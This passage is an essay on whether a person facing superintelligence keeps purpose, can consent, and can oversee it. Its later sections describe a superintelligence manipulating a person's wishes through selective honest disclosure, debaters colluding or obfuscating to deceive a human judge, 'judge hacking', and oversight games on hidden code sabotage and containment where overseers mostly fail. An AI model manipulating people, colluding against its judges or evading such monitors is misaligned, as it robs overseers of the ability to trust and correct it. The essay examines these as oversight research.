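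But most of these purposes require a particular person rather than a clever one. Joan can remember her grandmother perfectly well with a human brain. Enhancement might even make Joan less able to do what others want of her, since the bride wants to hear from her old friend and may not feel that a superintelligence is that friend.

### Whether doing good has to make a difference

Hammerton explains a stricter view of meaning from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. On this view, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. If machines can produce everything valuable without us, it seems our lives will fail this test. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good things around us isn't enough, and offers his own theory, on which it can make a life meaningful.

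Hammerton finds the theory plausible but objects that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. Joan's case may not depend on that defence. If her brother wants her to visit, her visit produces something the machine can't, even by Metz's standard. That contribution may be too small to give meaning to a thousand years, but plenty of people today do little more than look after those close to them, and we don't usually call their lives meaningless.

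Agatonović (2025) objects more broadly that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and values are tied to work, through which people have traditionally realised themselves. If work means paid employment, the German pensioners who were as satisfied after leaving their jobs as before are evidence against this. The objection is more plausible if work means making or doing something that matters to others. Joan then has a problem if nobody needs her work, whether or not she grows.

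### Peer's table legs

Another way out is to use autopotency to change what one wants. *Complex Novelty* discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer lives in a simulated world, where a program he set up gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has spent 67 years studying the brain and has written more than 300 comic operas. Now he makes table legs. He has made 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

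Yudkowsky finds Peer's carving horrifying, because Peer learns nothing from the latest table leg that he didn't learn from the earlier ones. Bostrom uses Peer to distinguish boredom from boringness. Peer can edit his mind to stop feeling bored, but his life remains boring.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay defended the simple pleasure of making things, without having to justify each one by what it teaches. Bostrom has some sympathy with this. He writes that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on someone's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier. (The number is one more than Peer's table legs.)

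Tea is an easier case because nobody builds a life around it. Joan can have a cup while she thinks about her brother or a proof, whereas Peer's new passion pushes out everything he used to care about. *In Praise of Boredom*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, suggests that we shouldn't tire of the most basic activities, such as breathing, or of the highest, such as valuing other minds, but should look for novelty in between. By that standard, Joan could reasonably edit her mind never to tire of her brother's company. Editing it never to tire of table legs would only hide that she had nothing better to do.

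### Whether a greater mind runs out sooner

A greater mind learns faster, so it might use up everything interesting sooner. Yudkowsky believes the supply of good problems would stay ahead of such a mind, partly because of a comparison with apes in his early essay *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002). We quickly tire of tasks that would occupy an ape for years, but we have found many more interesting things to do than apes have.

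A more able mind runs out of good problems sooner if its solving speed grows faster than its supply of problems. Suppose a mind ten times as able as Joan's solves each problem ten times as fast. If the supply grows with the square of ability, that mind has 100 times as many problems, and they last ten times as long. If the supply grows only with the square root, it has about 3.2 times as many and finishes them in about a third of the time.

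Yudkowsky treats the square as a very cautious guess, because the number of problems a mind can represent doubles with each extra unit of size. But most of those problems are too easy, too hard or too much alike to be fun, and nobody has measured how many are left. The comparison with apes supports him, though it covers only the step from apes to humans.

He also points to a puzzle about very simple computers called Turing machines. Among those that eventually stop, the longest run is 1 step for machines with one internal state, 6 for two, 21 for three, 107 for four and 47,176,870 for five. No single program can calculate the whole series, which suggests that larger machines keep doing things no one could predict from a summary of the smaller ones. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but inconclusive. Even if the supply of new mathematical facts is endless, Joan may not find them interesting.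 One reader couldn't see how solving an endless series of irrelevant problems was better than making table legs.

A discovery can be new to Joan even if others have already made it. Bostrom predicts that the world will be most interesting around the arrival of superintelligence and perhaps for a decade afterwards, then much less so, because the most important discoveries will already have been made. A later superintelligence could still spend ages learning what others had found, as Gowers did when he rediscovered the pattern in the cubes. But the reader who compared irrelevant problems to table legs thought this would stop being satisfying once people could copy insights directly from one brain to another, because learning the slow way would then feel like pretending.

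Perhaps constant novelty isn't so important. Bostrom jokes that his lectures are less novel to his students than the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. If novelty were all that mattered, our first years would be our best. He thinks that even a mind that had stopped growing could live as if inside a kaleidoscope, where the rules are familiar but the patterns keep changing. He also suggests that people who ran out of art could slightly alter what they found interesting, so that finer differences began to matter. Doing this once seems harmless, but after enough small alterations they might find themselves fascinated by making table legs.

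The prospect of running out of things to enjoy therefore gives Joan little reason to hurry to enhance herself. Yudkowsky doubts that one human brain could hold every distinct lesson from human history, so she could stay human for centuries and still have plenty to learn. Running out would count against staying human only if both she lived long enough to exhaust what a human can enjoy and a greater mind's supply of things to enjoy grew faster than its speed.

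### Offers that are too powerful

Yudkowsky proposes that people no longer be offered effortless power. He discusses John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which machines called Sophotechs will alter a citizen's mind on request. A father warns his son Phaethon that he will be tempted either to remove his human weaknesses by sudden mental surgery or to indulge them. No one will stop him from ruining himself or be allowed to cure him against his will.

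Yudkowsky complains that people in this world have to be strong every moment of their lives. If Joan had a one in a thousand chance each day of accepting an offer she would otherwise refuse, her chance of holding out for ten years would be only about 3%. He calls such temptations devil's offers because the trouble comes from someone stronger handing people a dangerous power before they have grown into it.

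He would have people earn these powers. Instead of buying a change to her brain, Joan would have to learn enough neuroscience to make it herself, and for the most dangerous changes she might even have to make the discoveries. He hopes that by the time people are clever enough to do something disastrous to themselves, they will be clever enough not to. He points out that nobody calls gravity a tyrant for not floating people into space, and that they can still get there by building a spaceship.

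*Free to Optimize* supports this with the example of legal precedent, which makes the law predictable so that people can plan their lives around it. Before Yudkowsky learned this, he thought that judges followed old decisions out of respect for the past, which seemed foolish to him because later judges know more. A superintelligence could make enhancement predictable in the same way, with fixed rules about what it will and won't install for anyone, even when an exception would help.

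This would restore much of what Joan was looking forward to. Learning would again be the way to become more able, so growth would be an achievement. The delay would do her little harm, because she isn't ill or ageing, and the rule needn't cover her brother's treatment. But the superintelligence would have to refuse a competent adult who wanted to change her own mind, and she might resent that more than a natural limit, because the superintelligence could have chosen to help her.

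Enhancement might also take effort only for a time. Yudkowsky expects that a mind that keeps growing will eventually be able to rewrite itself, unless something prevents it. Joan might work for 500 years to reach that point and then find that she could gain every further ability without effort. She would have had a purpose until then, but afterward she would have to limit herself to keep one.

### Limits that Joan could lift

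Suppose nobody withholds anything, and Joan decides not to use the shortcut. She studies harmony for ten years, though the superintelligence could install the knowledge in her at any time. It isn't obvious that her effort is real if she can end it whenever she likes.

In one respect, an achievement clearly keeps its value when the effort was optional. A marathon runner can step off the course at any mile and take a bus home, but nobody thinks this makes her race a pretence, and finishing is admirable partly because she could have stopped. Alexander points out that people can already hire a helicopter to the top of Everest, and climbers still take pride in climbing it. If Joan wants to have *learned* harmony, the installation can't give her that, so the option takes nothing from her achievement.

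But the installation would give Joan the same skill as ten years of practice, whereas the bus doesn't make the runner fit. On a bad day, when she can't get four voices to move together, she has to remind herself why she is doing this at all. *Singularity Fun Theory* raises a similar question about whether unhappiness is real if you could switch it off. Yudkowsky would be willing to edit out the feeling that only unavoidable things are real. That edit might help Joan, and it is a much smaller change than Peer's because she would still care about music, not table legs.

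Hikers who carry rescue beacons face a mild version of this problem. According to Martin and Pope (2012), in *The Influence of Hand-Held Information and Communication Technology on Visitor Perceptions*, visitors say wilderness is special partly because they must rely on themselves and feel accomplished when they overcome risk with their own skills. In their survey of 235 overnight visitors to a Californian wilderness, the 40% who called themselves risk-takers were more likely than the others to say they would take extra chances if they carried such technology.

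Martin and Pope also describe an experiment by Holden on guided Outward Bound trips in North Carolina. All the leaders carried satellite phones, but only some groups of students knew it. The groups that knew felt no safer and no more comfortable taking risks than the others. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that people can be absorbed in a challenge without thinking much about the possibility of rescue. But Holden didn't ask about accomplishment, and a satellite phone brings help slowly, if at all, while Joan's superintelligence would catch her before she hit the ground.

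For people who need real danger, Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the machines won't help. Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in the book, but asks what should happen when a climber dying in a crevasse changes her mind. She might agree on a safe word in advance, but then she could escape the danger again. Coon has already proposed a version of the idea in *Hike at Your Own Risk*, which argues for designating some American wilderness as no-rescue areas.

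A person could also choose to forget that the way out exists. Alexander imagines a superintelligent person spending a century as Napoleon, with little or no memory of her real life. The struggle would feel real, but Yudkowsky doubts that the original person can consent on behalf of someone who doesn't know he is in a simulation. If Napoleon is miserable in Russia, he has a good claim to be let out, but he doesn't know whom to ask.

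Joan doesn't need anything so drastic to learn harmony. She could ask the superintelligence to wait a month before honouring any request to install it. She then couldn't skip the learning in a moment of weakness, but she could still change her mind if she came to think the project was a mistake. Limits like this can support real effort and achievement, but they can't make the effort necessary. Someone who wants to be needed will have to look to other people, such as Joan's brother or the bride.

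### Which future has the problem

Effortless enhancement changes even the life of someone who refuses it. If Joan stays human, her brain will still find plenty of things hard, but she could lift its limits at any moment if the superintelligence will enhance anyone who asks. When she struggles with a proof, she knows that she could understand it by tomorrow.

Joan can find purpose equally well whether she becomes superintelligent or is served by a superintelligence. In both futures, nobody needs her to survey land or cure diseases, but she can still set herself challenges and keep promises that only she can keep. Arena Magazine objects that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare in his solved world, even though most people there would want to change. That leaves a gap in the case for becoming superintelligent, but Bostrom's remedies for lost purpose depend on caring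 about how something is done and who does it, and a superintelligence could care about both.

The remaining differences are small, and some favor becoming superintelligent while others favor staying human. A greater mind probably has more to discover, which will matter if Joan lives for a very long time. Staying human would give her a firmer hold on the friendships and traditions that supply the most natural purposes. An installed ability also isn't an achievement, so growth loses one of its attractions but keeps the others.

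How much any of this should worry Joan depends on how much purpose matters compared with pleasure, beauty and understanding. Hammerton's main criticism is that Bostrom suggests these other goods might make up for a loss of purpose without saying how to weigh them. Alexander's more practical complaint is that, having finished the book, he isn't sure he could write a story about people in utopia whose lives would strike us as happy and meaningful. *Singularity Fun Theory* had already suggested that our emotions suit a hostile universe, so stories set in our own world will make more sense to us. This may be why life in utopia seems empty to us, but it doesn't show that the people living it would find it fulfilling.

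Someone who thinks a life without necessary effort is hardly worth living has a reason to reject both of Joan's futures as they stand. She should want a superintelligence that refuses some requests, and she would need other people to want it too, because refusing the shortcut herself wouldn't make anyone need her again.

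## Whether people can consent to and oversee a mind far above their own

A superintelligence that refused some of Joan's requests for her own good, or that ran her hospital and her city, would be exercising power over her. If she is to be more than a pet, it needs her permission for what it does, and she or someone she trusts must be able to check whether it keeps to the terms. A human mind may not be capable of giving that permission or doing that checking, in which case Joan might have to become more intelligent just to be served safely.

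### How much Joan has to understand

On a demanding view of consent, Joan can agree to something only if she understands what it involves, what it might lead to and what the alternatives are. She could then consent to very little under a superintelligence, which will often have reasons she can't follow. But this view would also rule out much of the consent people give in ordinary life. Nobody doubts that Joan consented to having her gallbladder removed. She knew that she would be sore for a fortnight and that a few patients get infections, though she could not have named the artery the surgeon clipped.

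In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that people use consent to waive particular claims they have against others. When Joan agreed to an operation, she waived her claim not to be cut open, but only for that operation. She kept her other claims, so the surgeon still had no right to try out a new drug on her while she slept. She had to know which claim she was waiving, and the surgeon had to tell her honestly, in words she could follow, but she didn't have to understand surgery.

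By this standard, Joan can consent to a great deal, however far above her the superintelligence is. She can let it replace her knee, read her letters or manage her savings, because she knows what she is giving up in each case.

Joan's consent covers only what she agreed to, as she understood it. If a treatment for her arthritis also makes her less interested in her work, she hasn't consented to that, even if the superintelligence foresaw it and thought it harmless. A surgeon can list the few side effects that matter, but a superintelligence might foresee thousands, and Joan would have to rely on its judgement about which ones she would want to hear. She could tell it to do whatever it thinks best, but that would waive nearly all her claims at once, which is more like appointing a guardian than agreeing to an operation.

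Joan could get by with a limited understanding of surgery partly because other people understood it well. Surgeons review each other's results, give evidence in court and can end a bad colleague's career. If nobody can assess a superintelligence in this way, her consent is much less well founded. She can also waive only her own claims. If the superintelligence proposes to move a river, the people downstream have claims as well, and some will refuse.

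### When the servant shapes what Joan wants

Joan already wanted to be rid of her pain when she met the surgeon. A superintelligence that has talked to her every day for 30 years will have influenced most of what she wants. That influence is a harder problem for consent than her limited understanding.

The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. People often lower their wishes to fit what they can get. A superintelligence serving Joan could lower her wishes for her. Suppose she wants to move to the coast, and the superintelligence would find it easier if she stayed. It shows her the town in February, mentions how far her brother would have to travel, and never brings up the long evenings in June. After a month she tells it that she would rather stay. It has told her nothing false and done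 nothing without her agreement, but it has in effect decided what she would agree to.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines a similar problem in exchanges between AI systems and a human judge. An AI can follow the rules and make only honest statements while pursuing some other aim by choosing what to disclose. A ban on lying therefore doesn't protect Joan from this kind of influence.

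A superintelligence could not obey a ban on influencing Joan. When it presents options, it has to mention one first, and even its silence may affect her. Some influence is also welcome. If Joan asks it to help her learn to enjoy running, she has waived her claim against being influenced in that respect, as she might with a coach.

One test of influence Joan didn't ask for is whether it would still work if she knew about it. The length of her brother's journey is still a reason to stay after she learns why the superintelligence mentioned it, but the February pictures lose much of their force once she sees how the superintelligence chose them. The test detects crude manipulation, but flattery often works even on people who recognize it, and Joan may not be able to follow a full account of how the superintelligence affects her.

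Other people could help someone notice that a superintelligence had shaped their wishes, if it hadn't shaped everyone else's too. But the same superintelligence may be talking to everyone, as in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where the Minds designed the language people think in. A society could guard against this by letting some towns live without the superintelligence's advice for a generation. If people elsewhere increasingly wanted whatever was easiest for it to supply, and people in those towns didn't, that would be evidence that it was shaping what people want. People could notice this difference without following the superintelligence's reasoning. The comparison would be imperfect, since people who volunteered for such a town would be unusual to begin with.

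### Checking what one couldn't have done

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising control over it. Joan can't understand everything a superintelligence does, but she may be able to check its results, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, it can take days to seat 200 wedding guests so that no two enemies share a table, but anyone with the list of enemies can check a finished plan in an hour.

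Matrix multiplication is a more exact example. A matrix is a table of numbers. Suppose the superintelligence gives Joan three matrices, *A*, *B* and *C*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, and claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*. If her computer multiplied *A* by *B* itself using the method taught in schools, it would need about *n*³ multiplications of individual numbers.

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way to check. Joan tosses a coin *n* times and writes the results as a column of zeros and ones, *r*. Her computer multiplies *B* by *r*, then multiplies *A* by the result, and separately multiplies *C* by *r*. Each of these takes only about *n*² steps. It then compares:

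**A(Br) = Cr?**

The two sides always match if the claim is true, and differ at least half the time if it is false. Suppose an entry in *C* is wrong. One of Joan's coin tosses decides whether that entry affects its row of the answer. Changing only that toss changes the error in that row, so the error can't be zero for both heads and tails. A false claim therefore passes one round with a probability of at most ½, and all 20 rounds with a probability of at most 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the school method takes a trillion multiplications, while 20 rounds of checking take about six billion steps.

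There are much faster ways to multiply large matrices, and many researchers expected to find one that takes only about *n*² steps, which would have left checking with hardly any advantage over multiplying. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the best possible method takes about *n*^2.25 steps, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). So for large enough matrices, no mind can multiply in as few steps as Joan's computer needs to check the product. The matrices have to become 10,000 times wider for this advantage to grow tenfold.

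Greater intelligence doesn't help the superintelligence cheat on this test, as long as it has to produce *C* before Joan tosses her coins and can't predict or influence how they land.

Joan could also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for this in each round by including both how often a correctly performed check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. If Joan's mistakes raise the chance of passing a false claim from 50% to 55% a round, the chance that it passes all 20 rounds is still only about 1 in 156,000. But this assumes her mistakes are independent. If she has a blind spot and the superintelligence knows about it, she will make the same mistake in all 20 rounds.

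### A proof accepted by five experts

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem; the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A computer had already checked the proof, and in November a committee of five outside experts accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

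The experts could assess in about a month a proof that nobody had managed to find in decades. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, but people still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what physicists mean by the theory. The committee also objected that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit, a fault that proof checkers aren't designed to detect.

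Joan couldn't have sat on that committee. She would have to trust the experts, as she trusts the engineers who inspect bridges, and that seems reasonable as long as such experts exist. But a superintelligence may produce proofs too long for anyone to read, and plans for hospitals and rivers with no proof at all.

### Two AIs and a human judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method for overseeing AI more capable than people in *AI safety via debate* (2018). One AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge who couldn't have found the answer decides who has won. The debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until it concerns something the judge can check.

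If the superintelligence proposed a flood scheme for Joan's river, a second AI might object that one culvert was too narrow. The first would show the survey it had used to set the width. The second would reply that a landslip had since changed the stream above the culvert. Joan could then walk up the valley with her instruments and find out which AI was right, without understanding the rest of the scheme.

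In theory, debate greatly extends what a limited judge can decide. Suppose an AI claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million billion. Nobody can check them all, so the judge asks the AI to split its total into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and the critic picks it. The AI then splits that count in the same way, and after about 50 rounds they reach a single number, which the judge can test for being prime. *AI safety via debate* proves that, with perfect players, a judge of modest computing power can decide any question that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, even if the computer would take longer than the age of the universe.

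The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of bits she must inspect grows only logarithmically with the size of the question, so making the question a thousand times larger adds only a small fixed amount to her reading.

These results depend on the debaters' abilities. In the primes example, the critic has to identify which half contains the error, and it may not be able to. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computing, even against a far more powerful liar. However, the debater has to write out in full an argument that people could judge, which for a flood scheme might mean documenting every stone.

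### Errors that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also exploit the critic's ignorance. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) credits Barnes and Christiano with identifying this problem in 2020. The debater on the wrong side makes an argument so long and complicated that the critic has no short, simple reply. If the debater breaks a false conclusion into 1,000 difficult claims, the critic may be sure that at least one is false but not know which. If the critic has to choose one at random, it will usually pick a true one and lose.

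*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution that changes the critic's job. The first AI, the prover, still breaks its argument into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, now gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. To win, the prover must point to a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither AI can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by hiding an error so well that it can't find the error either. The estimator needs only about as much computing power as the prover.

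This method also rejects some sound arguments. Suppose a conclusion follows only if 100 independent claims are all true. If each claim is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, it is only about 37% likely. No person could reliably tell 99.9% confidence from 99%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities don't much affect the conclusion. Ten separate pieces of evidence, most of which could be wrong without undermining the conclusion, would make a more stable argument than a chain of 100 claims. If the prover can't find a stable argument for a true conclusion, the judge will reject that conclusion, which is safer than accepting false ones.

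The first version of this work defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this, more than a year later. Theorems about how to check a superintelligence also need checking, and mistakes in definitions are easy to miss.

### How far above the judge an AI can be

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested how oversight holds up as the gap in ability widens. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to oversee the other, then estimated how an overseer would do against a model 400 Elo points stronger. Elo is a rating scale used in chess, and a similar scale ranks chatbots by which answers people prefer. On that scale, people would prefer the answer of a model rated 400 points higher about ten times in eleven.

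The estimates also let the overseer work in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

| Game | What the overseeing side must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading the arguments | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
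| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate's much higher success rate is misleading, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while random play would almost never win the other games. The judge therefore gained almost nothing from the debate at this gap. Success rates fall further as the gap grows, and the gap between Joan and a superintelligence would be much greater than 400 points, if anyone could measure it on such a scale.

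The debate results are also somewhat encouraging. On one set of questions, stronger debaters were no better than weaker ones at misleading the judge, while stronger judges made better decisions. So improving the judge may help even if she never catches up with the debaters. But Engels and colleagues assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other, and noted that advanced ones might cooperate to deceive the judge. Joan has reason to worry about this if both of her debaters are copies of her servant.

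Newer experiments have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate can improve the feedback a weaker judge gives, at least on tasks whose answers others can verify. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AIs work through their disagreement together, step by step. In one pair of models, the weakest judges did 6.3% better with the cooperative format, while two groups of stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Weak judges seem to find it easier to check an agreement than to choose between two clever opponents, but this helps little if the AIs have agreed on something false.

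These tests used AI models as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that such models are a poor stand-in for people, who did change their minds for the better after a debate, especially when they had been unsure at first. That is good news for Joan, but the paper also warns that people rely on intuitions and biases that an advanced AI may learn to exploit, a problem researchers call judge hacking.

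Joan would also need oversight that keeps working for a very long time. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how long control lasts if a single failure permanently ends it. With a 1% risk of such a failure each year, there is an even chance of losing control within 69 years. For a 90% chance of keeping it for 1,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 10,000.

### Questions with no proof to check

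Most of what Joan wants to know about her future can't be checked automatically, as a matrix product can. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, so no automatic test can cover everything that matters about them. There is no agreed definition of "good for her" against which to test a claim that some way of living would be good for Joan. If the claim is wrong, the harm may not show for a century, and by then she may have come to like what is harming her.

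Debate can still settle parts of such a question. Suppose the superintelligence proposes to make Joan permanently calm. One debater says that people who have had the treatment are content, and the other says that they visit their friends less often. Joan can have somebody count the visits. But she will have to decide for herself whether being calm is worth missing her friends less, because checking a smaller fact can't settle that.

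The theory of debate treats human judgement as correct at this last step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it as an oracle, a source of answers that the rest of the procedure takes as given. That is sensible for studying debate, because the aim is to make AI do what people would approve of. But if the superintelligence has spent ten years making Joan fond of calm, the oracle is already biased. Even if both debaters were honest and every step were valid, the debate would still end in the verdict that her servant had prepared. This kind of oversight can therefore protect Joan's values only if something else has already kept the superintelligence from shaping them.

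The stability condition suggests a useful rule for arguments about how to live. Joan should be suspicious of any argument that would fail if one of its many imprecise premises were slightly off, however clever it sounds. She would miss some true insights, but she could protect much of her life from clever talk.

How much Joan would miss depends on what a greater mind might discover about good lives. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, suggests that superintelligence in general might be like a chess program, whose games people can follow even though they could never play as well, or might go beyond anything people can understand. If good lives are like chess, Joan could often recognise good advice once she had heard it, but otherwise she could only take the superintelligence's word for it.

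### OpenAI's proposed limits

People could also limit how far AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers, instead of improving the overseers. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Unlike the merger that Buterin hoped would let people keep pace with AI, this plan would hold back AI's capabilities.

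Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check that developers obey it, or provide a penalty if they don't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That seems too harsh for a first proposal, but a limit that nobody enforces, and that the people who set it can raise, would not restrain a developer who wanted to go further. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, finds it absurd that the head of a leading AI company complains about the speed of AI. Altman and Brockman answer that a company that slows down alone will fall behind, which is a fair reason to want shared rules.

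OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested limits based on perplexity and other measurements about a week earlier, partly because he expects current ways of auditing models to become less reliable.

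Critics of that earlier suggestion doubted that the scores would be comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into smaller pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece. Suppose a sentence has a total surprisal of 24 bits under each of two models. If one model divides the sentence into eight pieces, it averages three bits per piece, for a perplexity of 2³ = 8. If the other divides it into 12, it averages two bits per piece, for a perplexity of 2² = 4. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this would be easy. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the post, thought a developer could easily make a model's score worse while hardly reducing the abilities that matter.

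A more serious problem is that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the measure but thinks it leaves out at least half of what matters. OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on perplexity alone would have allowed almost all the progress made in the nearly three years between them.

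Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, doubts that intelligence comes in amounts. He compares intelligence scores to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, but diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard, so the steps don't measure equal amounts of hardness. This doesn't rule out limits, because someone could ban minerals harder than corundum without knowing how much harder diamond is. It is a bigger problem for a limit *relative to people*, which is supposed to rise as they improve. Perplexity describes only the model, so someone would still have to decide how much people had improved and how much that should loosen the limit.

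A strict version of this plan would rule out Joan's first offer as it stands, because a superintelligence as far above her as she is above a mouse could not exist until people had grown a great deal or learned to oversee it some other way. Her brother might wait longer for his cure. People who were happy to stay human would also have a new reason to grow, because everyone's access to better AI would partly depend on it. If only some people grew, the limit on AI might rise to suit them, leaving Joan under a mind that her neighbours could oversee but she couldn't.

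### Whether safe service requires growth

A person can oversee some of a superintelligence's work without being as intelligent as it is. A modest mind with a computer is enough to check matrix products and many proofs. More capable judges also seem to judge debates more accurately, so moderate enhancement might make a person safer without making them the machine's equal.

But if the servant designs that enhancement, it could shape her judgement along with her intelligence, as a company could if it trained its own inspector. People could reduce this risk by starting early, while the AI helping them is still close enough to human ability for others to check its work. They could also form a chain, with unenhanced people overseeing slightly enhanced ones, who oversee more enhanced ones, and so on up to the superintelligence. Each link would need to be very reliable, because small risks add up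 along the chain, as they do over a series of upgrades.

Joan could instead ask the superintelligence only to treat her brother, build her house and answer questions of fact. She could then judge most of its work by whether her brother walks more easily and whether the roof leaks. Outsiders could test the treatment on volunteers first. She could refuse what is hardest to check, such as advice on what to want and changes to her mind. These terms are narrow enough for the kind of consent that Manson and O'Neill describe, but the superintelligence would still have the power to break them. Someone would have had to establish that it was trustworthy before it became too strong to stop. Joan can't make up for a failure to do so by becoming cleverer afterwards if the same superintelligence is in charge of her upgrade.

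These terms suit someone who wants to remain human. If Joan wants to become superintelligent, she has to let the servant alter her mind, and she can check that work less well than anything else it does for her.
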